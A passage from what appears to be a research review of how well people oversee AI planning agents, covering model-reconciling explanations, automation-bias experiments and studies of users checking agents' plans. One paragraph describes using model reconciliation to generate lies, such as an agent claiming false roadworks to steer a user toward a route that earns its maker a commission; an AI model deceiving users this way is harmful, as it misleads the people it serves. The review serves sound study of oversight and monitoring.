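The study provides good evidence that people can follow a correct explanation of this kind, but almost none about whether they would catch a mistake. Chakraborti and colleagues warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting an unworkable plan, but never showed them one. They also treated the robot's map as correct throughout and included no comparison group without access to explanations.

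In the same study, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully explicable plans had an average cost of 16 and needed none. These averages come from partly different maps, so the true ratio between the costs may differ. Participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this to the game's penalties, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of working out the best route.

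Krarup and colleagues tested contrastive explanations with 20 volunteers, who used the researchers' system to explore a warehouse plan. All 20 could ask questions and see alternative plans, and for ten of them the system also highlighted the differences and costs. Those ten reported a median satisfaction of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the others, and asked more questions (5.1 on average, compared with 3.7). The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for a comparison of 20 people, so the test presumably counted every answer as a separate observation. Since both groups received a comparison of plans, the study tests how to display one.

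Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024), in *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, ran a larger experiment with 128 people. A planner had produced weekly schedules for a home battery, an electric car and three household appliances, to minimise energy bills for two fictional people, Alice and Bob. Sixty-five participants saw only the schedules. The other 63 also had to ask at least five contrastive questions about each schedule, such as what would happen if the washing machine ran at another time, and the system showed them how much the change would add to the bill. Everyone then rated the schedules from 1 to 7.

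| Rating | With explanations | Without | p-value (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, Alice | 5.72 | 5.34 | 0.033 |
| Satisfaction, Bob | 5.63 | 5.02 | 0.010 |
| Easy to understand, Alice | 5.58 | 5.22 | 0.055 |
| Easy to understand, Bob | 5.33 | 5.08 | 0.169 |
| Useful, Alice | 5.94 | 5.57 | 0.029 |
| Useful, Bob | 5.58 | 5.20 | 0.076 |

The explanations made people more satisfied, but the evidence that they made the schedules easier to understand is weak. The median participant who received explanations spent 55 minutes on the study, compared with 15 minutes for those who didn't, largely because the planner took about two minutes to answer each new question.

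In the group without explanations, 13 of the participants' written comments questioned the timing of individual tasks in Bob's schedule, compared with three in the group with explanations. The schedules were the cheapest that met the stated requirements, so many of these doubts were probably mistaken, and it was good that the explanations removed them. But Liu and colleagues did not test a faulty schedule. If explanations remove doubts equally well when a plan is bad, they will increase overreliance.

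### A plan can be best by the wrong model

Model reconciliation shows that a plan is good according to the agent's model, but it cannot show that the model is true. Suppose the roadworks on route A finished yesterday, so the route's cost is 4, as the user thought, but the agent's model hasn't been updated. The agent tells the user that roadworks add 6 to A's cost, and this explanation still meets both formal conditions. The user gives up a correct belief for a false one and accepts route B, whose cost is 3 higher than A's.

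According to Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), researchers who study model-reconciling explanations usually assume, without saying so, that the agent's model is correct, that the agent knows the user's model at least approximately, and that neither model involves uncertainty. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* relaxes the last assumption by letting the user hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. The agent then looks for an explanation that makes its conclusion more probable to the user and conflicts as little as possible with the user's existing beliefs. But an explanation that fits those beliefs is also easy to accept when it is false.

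An agent can also mislead deliberately. Sreedharan and colleagues show how to use model reconciliation to generate lies, including lies meant to benefit the human-robot team. An agent whose maker earned a commission on route B could search for the smallest false claim that would make B look best, such as "There are roadworks on A." Hardwig raises the same worry about experts with a stake in the answer. Users can protect themselves if the explanation contains a claim they can check elsewhere. Looking up roadworks takes a few seconds, far less time than comparing every route.

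Even a true explanation may leave the user with the wrong plan. The user's picture in the formal condition is of the agent's model, including the agent's goal and costs, and not of what the user wants. An agent that considers only price could explain the £548 fare by saying that it was looking for the cheapest ticket. The traveller would fully understand the choice but might still want the refundable seat.

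In the home-energy experiment, several participants who received explanations were concerned that the dryer should run after the washing machine. Liu and colleagues had considered including that rule but left it out, partly to save computing time. A schedule could therefore be the cheapest under the planner's model but run the dryer too early to be useful. Comparing the costs of two schedules would not reveal the missing rule, which participants noticed because they knew that clothes are washed before they are dried.

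In such cases the agent's model needs correcting. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) extends model reconciliation to let the user correct the agent's model or suggest actions for its plan. To do this, Belle's theory separates what is true from what the agent knows and covers agents with false beliefs.

An agent also rarely knows what its user believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to expect people to describe their whole mental model to a robot. Its system instead gives a language model the user's question and the robot's own data, and has it predict how the user's mental model differs from the robot's. This makes the method more practical, but if the prediction is wrong, the robot may correct a mistake the user hasn't made and overlook their actual mistake.

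### Joining planners and verifiers to language models

Most agents built on language models have no explicit model of the task to compare with anything. Such an agent can write "I took B because of the roadworks on A" without having worked out how long either route would take, and researchers have to test separately whether agents follow the plans they state. An explicit model would not be enough by itself either, because few travellers could read a planner's input file. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) point out in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that a system is not explainable just because it reasons with symbols.

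One solution is to have the language model write the planning model and a classical planner find the plan. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of this work, describes this approach as more promising than having language models plan directly. The approach makes the methods described above usable again, because there is a planning model to correct and a planner that can compute the cost of alternative plans.

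But the language model may describe the wrong task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on Planetarium, a benchmark for translating ordinary language into planning problems, language models mostly produced descriptions with valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of the descriptions had the right meaning. These rates are probably out of date, because Planetarium dates from 2024 and models have improved a great deal since. This kind of error still matters, because a planner given the wrong task will return a valid plan for it. If the language model turns "under £600" into "as cheap as possible", the planner will choose the non-refundable ticket because it costs least.

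The system built by Fouilhé and colleagues uses language models only to translate between the user and the planner. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but there is no time in the evening for both dinner and the match. The parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" A language model turns this into a formal question, and a planning algorithm works out which goals conflict. Another language model then tells the parent that they would need to cancel the match. Because the algorithm finds the conflict, rather than a language model, it is real as far as the planner's model goes. The language models could still mistranslate the question or the result.

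Other researchers check plans that language models have written. *As You Wish* (2026) describes a system that plans missions for farm robots. Language models write both the plan and the rules for checking it, using a logic that can express the order in which events must happen. A separate language model that has not seen the earlier work then does the verification in place of a human overseer. This can catch a plan that breaks the rules, but if the system misunderstood the farmer in the same way when writing the plan and the rules, the plan will pass. The check therefore depends on somebody knowing what the farmer meant, just as Hardwig's chain of experts depends on somebody having the relevant knowledge.

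He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, keep people involved in writing the rules. For each area of work, such as airline customer service, a language model drafts formal rules from the company's written policy. People then compare the rules with the policy clause by clause and add any that are missing. The agent writes its plan in a small programming language that spells out every branch. Before the agent uses any tool, a verifier checks that

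- every tool call in the plan will have acceptable inputs;
- the plan cannot get stuck partway;
- no path through the plan breaks a rule.

In one example, a customer wants to cancel a reservation. The airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and the agent must first check that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights. The agent plans to look up the reservation, check when the customer booked it, and cancel it if that was less than 24 hours ago. The verifier rejects this plan because it leaves out the check for flights taken, and the agent has to repair it. If the agent runs out of attempts, it goes ahead with the best partly verified plan. A monitor then blocks any tool call that would break a rule, and the agent uses the plan to find another way to proceed.

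He, Desai and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. Agents using Soteria never broke a rule, while compliance under the other methods reached 93% at most. The design guarantees perfect compliance, since the monitor blocks every violation it has a rule for, so the number of tasks completed is more informative. Despite the stricter control, agents using Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as those using the best alternative.

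Soteria also addresses two of the ways a plan can escape checking. Its rules apply to the whole sequence of actions, so they can forbid a harmful combination of steps that each look safe, if someone has thought to write the rule. The agent may normally depart from its verified plan as long as it breaks no rule, but a strict mode holds it to the plan.

But the rules come from the company's policy, not the customer's wishes, so an agent could cancel the wrong one of two eligible reservations without breaking any of them. Formal rules could still make the agent ask the customer first. Soteria already expresses rules of the form "before every cancellation, there must be a successful check on the same reservation". If the agent had a tool for asking the user, a travel company could similarly require the user's explicit consent before every non-refundable purchase.

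## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

Formal rules stop only the mistakes somebody thought to forbid, so users have to notice the rest themselves. In the 1990s, psychologists began measuring how well people do this, mostly with simulated cockpits. The automated aids in these experiments were simple, but researchers have since found similar errors among people working with language models.

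### Missed events and wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated system didn't flag it, as when a traveller overlooks a non-refundable fare because the agent gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a traveller might pay for a fare because the agent wrote "fully refundable", even though the fare conditions on the same screen contradict this.

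*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. Their main task was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

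| Events | Number | Correct if a student always obeyed the aid | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gives right instruction | 88 | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid says nothing | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gives wrong instruction | 6 | 0 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All | 100 | 88 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" follows from the other averages in its column.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, although a glance at the gauges would have shown them the mistake, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

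The aid still raised the overall score by five events, so using it was sensible. But the students' supervision added less than one event to what they would have scored by always following the aid. They corrected 5.6 of its 12 errors but got five events wrong that it had got right.

On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and the students answered the questions afterwards, but it fits the distinction between what people believe about a system and how they use it.

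In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did adding a second person, although that person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Telling students that they must verify instructions didn't reliably help either. Students who had learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed the aid's wrong advice an average of 2.59 times out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. People warned about bad advice can check it when it arrives, but they have no cue to start checking when the aid misses an event.

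### Why people stop watching

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied how attention changes over time. Forty people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the varying one. When watching for malfunctions was people's only task, they noticed the system's failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

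Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and explained both omission and commission errors in terms of attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people give less of it to the one a machine appears to be handling. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they have no reason to give that task more. They may even look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. This explanation fits users of agents, who often hand over a task so that they can do something else.

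The review found these effects in both experts and beginners, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions prevent them. Its conclusion about instructions is slightly too pessimistic, because Skitka's training cut commission errors by about a third, although the errors remained common.

Expertise helps to a similar degree. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

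Experiments with language models have found similar results. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a language model's diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

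People also ignore good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, though the model did well by itself. Making users more suspicious across the board could therefore do as much harm as good.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

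People looking for something are more likely to miss it when it seldom appears. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments that varied how often a target appeared in the images people labelled. In one study, people missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one.

Part of the reason is that a suspicious detail is weaker evidence of an error when errors are rare. Suppose 80% of bad plans and 10% of good ones look odd to the user. If a fifth of all plans are bad, a plan that looks odd has a 67% chance of being bad. If one plan in a hundred is bad, the chance is only about 7%. A sensible user will then accept most odd-looking plans, including most of the bad ones among them.

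Under the rule for when to check, a lower chance of error also makes a check less valuable, so a shorter check may be rational. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model reviewing drafts that another AI had written about company accounts. The experimenters told the reviewer how often drafts contained errors and put a price on each look at the accounts. The reviewer looked less often as the stated error rate fell, which works out to about five fewer looks for a tenfold fall. In a separate test, one look caught 32% of errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. Unlike the AI reviewer, a human reviewer has to guess the error rate and may also get bored.

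Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce the share of targets missed. In the image-labelling studies, pooling people's judgements usually reduced errors, but when targets were rarest, the group missed a larger share of them. This happens whenever most individuals miss the target and the majority decides. If each person misses 55% of targets independently, a majority vote of seven people misses 61%. If one person's report were enough to flag a target, the seven would miss fewer than 2%, but they would also raise many more false alarms.

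As agents become more reliable, users will therefore probably catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of bookings and its user catches 60% of those, so 4% of bookings end up wrong. A better agent makes a mistake in 1% of bookings, and the user, who now expects everything to be fine, catches 20% of those, so 0.8% end up wrong. The user is much better off, but their checking now catches a mistake in only one booking in 500, down from about one in 17.

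The better agent could still do more harm if people trust it with bigger tasks. In this example, expected losses rise if the average loss from an uncaught mistake grows more than fivefold. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so people are least prepared to step in when they are most needed. People perform worst at catching rare, serious errors, so human approval is a weak safeguard for a company that relies on it to prevent them.

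### When explanations help

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people make better decisions with an AI's help when it explains its recommendations, since explanations could let them notice bad reasons. People judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

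*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the right exit from a maze. In some versions, the AI only named an exit, while in others it also highlighted a route there that participants could follow by eye. In difficult mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The route made little difference in easy mazes, since people could solve those themselves. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less.

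The two results are consistent if people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A highlighted route makes a difficult maze easy to check. When the AI highlights the words in a review that suggest a positive opinion, the user sees a reason for its answer but still has to read the review to find out whether the answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because the explanations didn't make checking easy enough. An explanation that doesn't help with checking can still make the recommendation more convincing.

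For the Lisbon booking, "I chose this fare because it offers the best value" is a persuasive explanation. If the agent instead showed the "non-refundable" line from the airline's page next to the price of the refundable seat, the traveller would have something they could check in seconds.

More recent evidence also suggests that people miss more errors when checking is harder, even if the information they need is on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule about which emissions to count,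 although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

Beck and colleagues also made half of the participants supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). A later analysis that allowed for differences between participants found no effect on accuracy. Users may similarly object less often to an agent's plan if they must write their own before rejecting it, but fewer objections don't necessarily mean worse decisions. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher rewards reduced overreliance. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may have been unable to detect the hard errors even with more effort.

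According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, clinicians defer more when an AI's output is hard to verify, and explanations don't consistently prevent this. Some explanations increased trust in wrong recommendations.

### Making people think first

Another approach keeps the recommendation the same but changes what the user must do before accepting it. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation have long used them, for instance by requiring a doctor to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

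*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions in an experiment with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. One design made participants decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than simply showing an explanation did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction would probably drop the most effective one.

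It is less clear whether cognitive forcing works on an AI's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, a language model had produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which might be a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

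Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most. In their raw figures, people who answered it accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was significant only in comparison with people who answered the what-if question. No version led to a significantly different acceptance rate from just clicking "Proceed".

A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and the participant, seems to contradict even that. In it, people who answered the question about assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback. However, it ranks the four groups in the reverse order of the raw figures, and it makes tasks with planted errors look easier, not harder as in the raw figures. This may be because the analysis predicted inaccurate feedback by mistake, in which case it would favour the question about assumptions. Until someone settles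 this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with 12 other people show more clearly what the questions changed. Five of the 12 had gone straight to the draft, and three had used the plan only for reference. Both kinds of question led people back to steps they had skipped and to the source material. One participant noticed that the plan assumed information missing from the source. Another found the what-if question an interruption. Such questions can evidently direct attention to a plan, but people also need to know what a good plan looks like.

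*Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give language models in decision-making, notes that some studies found cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions physicians who stopped responding to frequent alerts. Users would soon develop the same fatigue if an agent asked them a searching question before every action.

### From single recommendations to plans

In most of these experiments, each recommendation is a separate case with a known right answer. Skitka's students could always look at an accurate gauge, and radiologists can compare their ratings with an established diagnosis. A traveller deciding between the £548 and £590 fares has no right answer to check against. The experiments therefore measure how often people miss factual errors, but provide little evidence about whether people notice an implicit decision they would have made differently.

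The steps of a plan also depend on one another, so we can't infer how often people catch faulty plans from how often they catch faulty recommendations. An early mistake may become easier to spot as its consequences pile up, but it may also become harder. If an agent misreads the dates of a conference and books a flight, a hotel and an airport transfer for the wrong week, a traveller who compares the bookings with one another will find nothing wrong.

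Errors were far more common in these experiments than a user of a good agent would expect. The aid failed on 12 of 100 events in Skitka's first experiment, and Ghosh and colleagues planted errors in three of five plans. Because people catch fewer errors when errors are rare, the results may overstate how many mistakes users will catch in a reliable agent's plans. But users spending their own money may check more carefully than students earning course credit.

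Missing steps in a plan are the hardest mistakes to study in these experiments. When the aid in Skitka's experiment failed to announce an event, a gauge still moved, so an attentive student could see it. Physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions from the AI's messages about as often as factual errors, but they knew what a message to a patient should cover. If a travel plan doesn't include checking whether the conference has accepted the talk, the traveller would have to think of that check unprompted.

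## Experiments in which people check a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He and colleagues tested how well people judge and correct an agent's plan before it runs. The 248 participants, recruited online, each gave an agent six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations behind those of late 2026, and its tools were simulated, so the tasks involved no real money.

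### Six plans, three of them flawed

Everyone saw the agent's plan for each task, but only about half could edit it before it ran, by rewording, adding, deleting or splitting steps. Some participants in each half controlled the execution and could approve each action the agent proposed, give feedback on it or replace it with another. For the others, the agent ran by itself. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people, who controlled only the plan, only the execution, both or neither.

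Three of the six plans had a flaw. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan listed both transactions under one main step. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. Participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial and were supposed to split the step in two.

Participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. An answer scored 1, for calibrated trust, if the participant trusted a plan that the researchers had given their top rating or distrusted a plan that they had rated lower. Any other answer scored 0. If a participant had edited the plan, the score applied to the edited version.

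| Task | Flaw in the agent's plan | Calibrated trust (lowest to highest group) |
|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 0.11 to 0.27 |
| Credit card bill | No step to look up the full card number | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Television repair | An extra step that matched none of the agent's tools | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Alarms | None | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| Flights | None | 0.82 to 0.90 |
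| Trip to Japan | None | 0.75 to 0.85 |

Most people trusted both the flawed plans and the correct ones. Someone who trusted every plan without judging it would also have trusted the correct ones, so trusting them does not by itself show good judgement.

### What blanket trust would score

A person who trusts every plan without reading it scores 0 on the three flawed plans, 1 on the three correct plans and 0.5 overall. The four groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51.

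Someone who tossed a coin would also average 0.5. Let t꜀ be the share of correct plans that people trust and t𝒻 the share of flawed plans that they trust. With equal numbers of each,

average score = ½ × t꜀ + ½ × (1 − t𝒻) = 0.5 + ½ × (t꜀ − t𝒻)

The average exceeds 0.5 only if people trust correct plans more often than flawed ones. In the two groups that couldn't edit, the published scores imply that people trusted 87% of the correct plans and 87% of the flawed ones. If they had rejected every plan they distrusted, they would have rejected about 13% of each. Under the rule for when to check, a user who rejects plans at random like this loses more by checking than they gain.

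He and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between a plan's quality and users' trust in it, which missed the study's stricter threshold for statistical significance. This figure is more informative than the strong correlation they report, 0.72, between a plan's quality and calibrated trust in it. They take the stronger correlation as a sign that users calibrate their trust better when the plan is good, but the scoring produces such a correlation by itself. If everyone had trusted all six original plans, it would have been about 0.95, although nobody would have told a good plan from a bad one.

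The researchers suggest that the plans misled people by looking plausible, since all six were neatly structured and covered most of what the user asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The reward for finding a flaw was also small, at five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

Some of the flaws were hardly fair tests of judgement, however. The currency plan included both transactions the user had requested. The television repair plan ended by sending the user the reservation number, as the user had asked, but no tool matched that step, and in the researchers' sample run the agent requested the repair a second time. The quality ratings also predicted results poorly. When the agent worked entirely alone, the "flawed" credit card plan gave the right result 78% of the time, and the "correct" plan for Japan did so 6% of the time.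 The experiment is therefore good evidence that people couldn't tell which plans this particular agent would mishandle, but weaker evidence that they would overlook a plan that went against their own wishes.

### What editing and supervision changed

Letting people edit the plan or control its execution made little difference to how many tasks ended correctly overall, but the results differed greatly between tasks.

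| Task | No control | Plan only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card bill | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In the currency task, about one in nine of the people who could edit the plan ended up with both transactions. Nobody else did, because people who controlled only the execution could not add the missing action.

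Editing mostly made the other plans worse. It lowered the researchers' ratings of all three correct plans and of the television repair plan. Some participants complained that the plans were too detailed, and people deleted steps 394 times but added steps only 183 times, so they may have removed details that the agent needed. People who could edit also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They felt less confident about the plans but were no better at telling good plans from bad.

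Nobody could have seen from the plan how the trip to Japan would go wrong. The plan was to draw up several itineraries and choose one, which was sensible, but the agent then usually chose one that didn't match the request. When people could control the execution, the share of correct trips rose from about 5% to 22%. This control brought no significant improvement in any other task.

Even when it started from a top-rated plan, the agent gave a wrong result in 235 of 717 runs, nearly always because it filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but approving a plan does not protect users against the ones that remain.

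People judged finished results somewhat better than plans. Calibrated trust in the outcome averaged 0.64 to 0.66 in the four groups, after the researchers excluded plans that editing had made worse. Trusting every result would have scored 0.50 to 0.58, the share of those runs that succeeded. Controlling the execution did not significantly change this score.

### Planning together with the agent

People can also edit a plan to tell the agent something it doesn't know, even if the plan has no mistake. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research that lets users do this. The agent first asks a question if the request is unclear, then shows a plan in ordinary sentences. The user can edit the plan directly or by sending a message, and the agent starts work only when the user accepts it. Suppose a user asks for a laptop charger and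 the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request is clear and the plan is reasonable, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can change that step.

The plan is a list of sentences because users have to understand it. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a plan written as a computer program could express far more, such as what to do in different circumstances, but would be harder to read.

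The test used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires agents to browse the web, read files and run code. A language model played the user. The agent alone answered 30.3% of the questions correctly. It answered 42.6% correctly when the simulated user ran on a more capable model than the agent's, and 51.9% when the simulated user was no more capable but had extra information about each question, including a plan written by a person.

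These gains show how much good advice can help an agent, but they don't show that people catch bad plans. The simulated user also helped during the run and supplied an answer whenever the agent had none, which happened in 18% of tasks with the well-informed version. Real users rarely have a correct plan already, and a user who has one has less need to check the agent's.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people supervise three tasks at once. Seven edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Four found that the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it ignored their changes. Five disliked how wordy the plans were and how much some steps contained. The researchers didn't count the mistakes people found in the plans. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports that, in what appear to be the same sessions, ten of twelve attempts to calculate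 a family's savings from annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer, although everyone could edit the plan. One user found that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, an implicit decision that an agent might make only when it reaches the aquarium's price list.

People can more easily act on what they discover in a plan if they can still change it. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa*, a document editor for scientists in which an agent proposes a plan for a task such as a literature search. The scientist can edit the steps, take over some of them, run them one at a time and correct each result before the next step uses it. If an edit makes the later steps pointless, the agent replaces them.

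Sixteen researchers in computing and related fields worked on two open questions from their own projects, one with Cocoa and the other with a chat version of the same agent, which ran on GPT-4o. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness didn't differ significantly. They spent about 34% of the session passively reading the agent's output with Cocoa and 54% with chat.

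Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps in their Cocoa plans, added 12 and deleted 4, often because of an earlier step's results. One person reran a search to include papers from their preferred venues, then changed the rest of the plan accordingly. Others stopped after each step so that later steps wouldn't build on a mistake.

Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa in their own work for a week. In the laboratory, people had handed nearly everything to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. Over the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions and the main idea of a project. This roughly matches the division between means and ends, in which the agent finds papers and the scientist decides what the research is for.

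Feng and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors, which would be hard in open-ended research with no agreed right answer. The chat version also had no editable plan, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of seeing a plan from the benefit of revising it during the run. The better ratings show people felt more in control. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* also controlled their plans, but most of the plans didn't improve.

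### Asking about decisions instead of showing a plan

To edit a plan well, users have to notice what it leaves open. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues (2026) tried asking users about these open decisions directly. Aporia is a programming tool in which an agent reads the existing program and the developer's goal, then asks the developer a series of yes-or-no questions. For a website that manages conference paper submissions, one question is "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" The developer can open the arguments for each answer and the relevant code. Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list and writes tests for each one. The agent writes the feature only when the developer tells it to.

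The researchers compared Aporia with the planning workflow in Claude Code, in which the agent writes a plan in prose and the developer reviews it. Fourteen programmers used each tool for 25 minutes to add a feature to the conference website. One feature controlled who could see which details of a paper, and the other listed suitable reviewers. Both tools ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a difference in models can't explain the results.

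Afterwards, the programmers described the rules their program enforced, without being able to look at it. The researchers then compared these descriptions with the code.

| Measure | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules described per programmer | 10.93 | 10.43 |
| Described rules that contradicted the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that the programmer didn't mention | 1.71 | 2.57 |
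| Mental demand (average rating) | 2.50 | 2.43 |

Only the difference in contradictions was statistically significant. These errors can be serious. One programmer wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let those users open the papers.

Programmers made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. They made 13.5 times as many in answer to a question, as expected, since Aporia works by asking questions. The overall count is less certain because the researchers had to divide free-form messages to Claude Code into separate decisions. Still, nine programmers mentioned that Aporia had raised matters they hadn't thought of. After using Claude Code, seven began to doubt their design only when they had to describe it, and one of them said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan."

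People can also answer the agent's questions without thinking about them. One programmer admitted clicking "yes" on some without much thought, and others found some questions irrelevant or too obvious. Most didn't always look at the tests, which they found too long, but they often returned to the short list of decisions. The agent may also fail to identify an important choice, so developers can't rely on its questions to cover them all.

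Another limit is that the main measure captures only how well people knew what their program did, so a developer who carelessly chose to leave the papers open to everyone, and remembered doing so, would get full marks. Knowing what the program does still matters for deference, because it lets people reconsider their choices, which they have no reason to do if they have a false picture of the program.

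*Waypoint* (2026) describes a way to include such decisions in an ordinary written plan. It instructs a coding agent to mark any choice that is new or departs from the project's conventions, and to give its reason and the alternative it rejected. The agent also asks the developer about choices that can't be settled from the existing code, and checks its finished draft for hidden assumptions. An AI travel agent that followed similar instructions might write, "I will take the cheapest fare even if it is non-refundable. I considered looking only at refundable fares."

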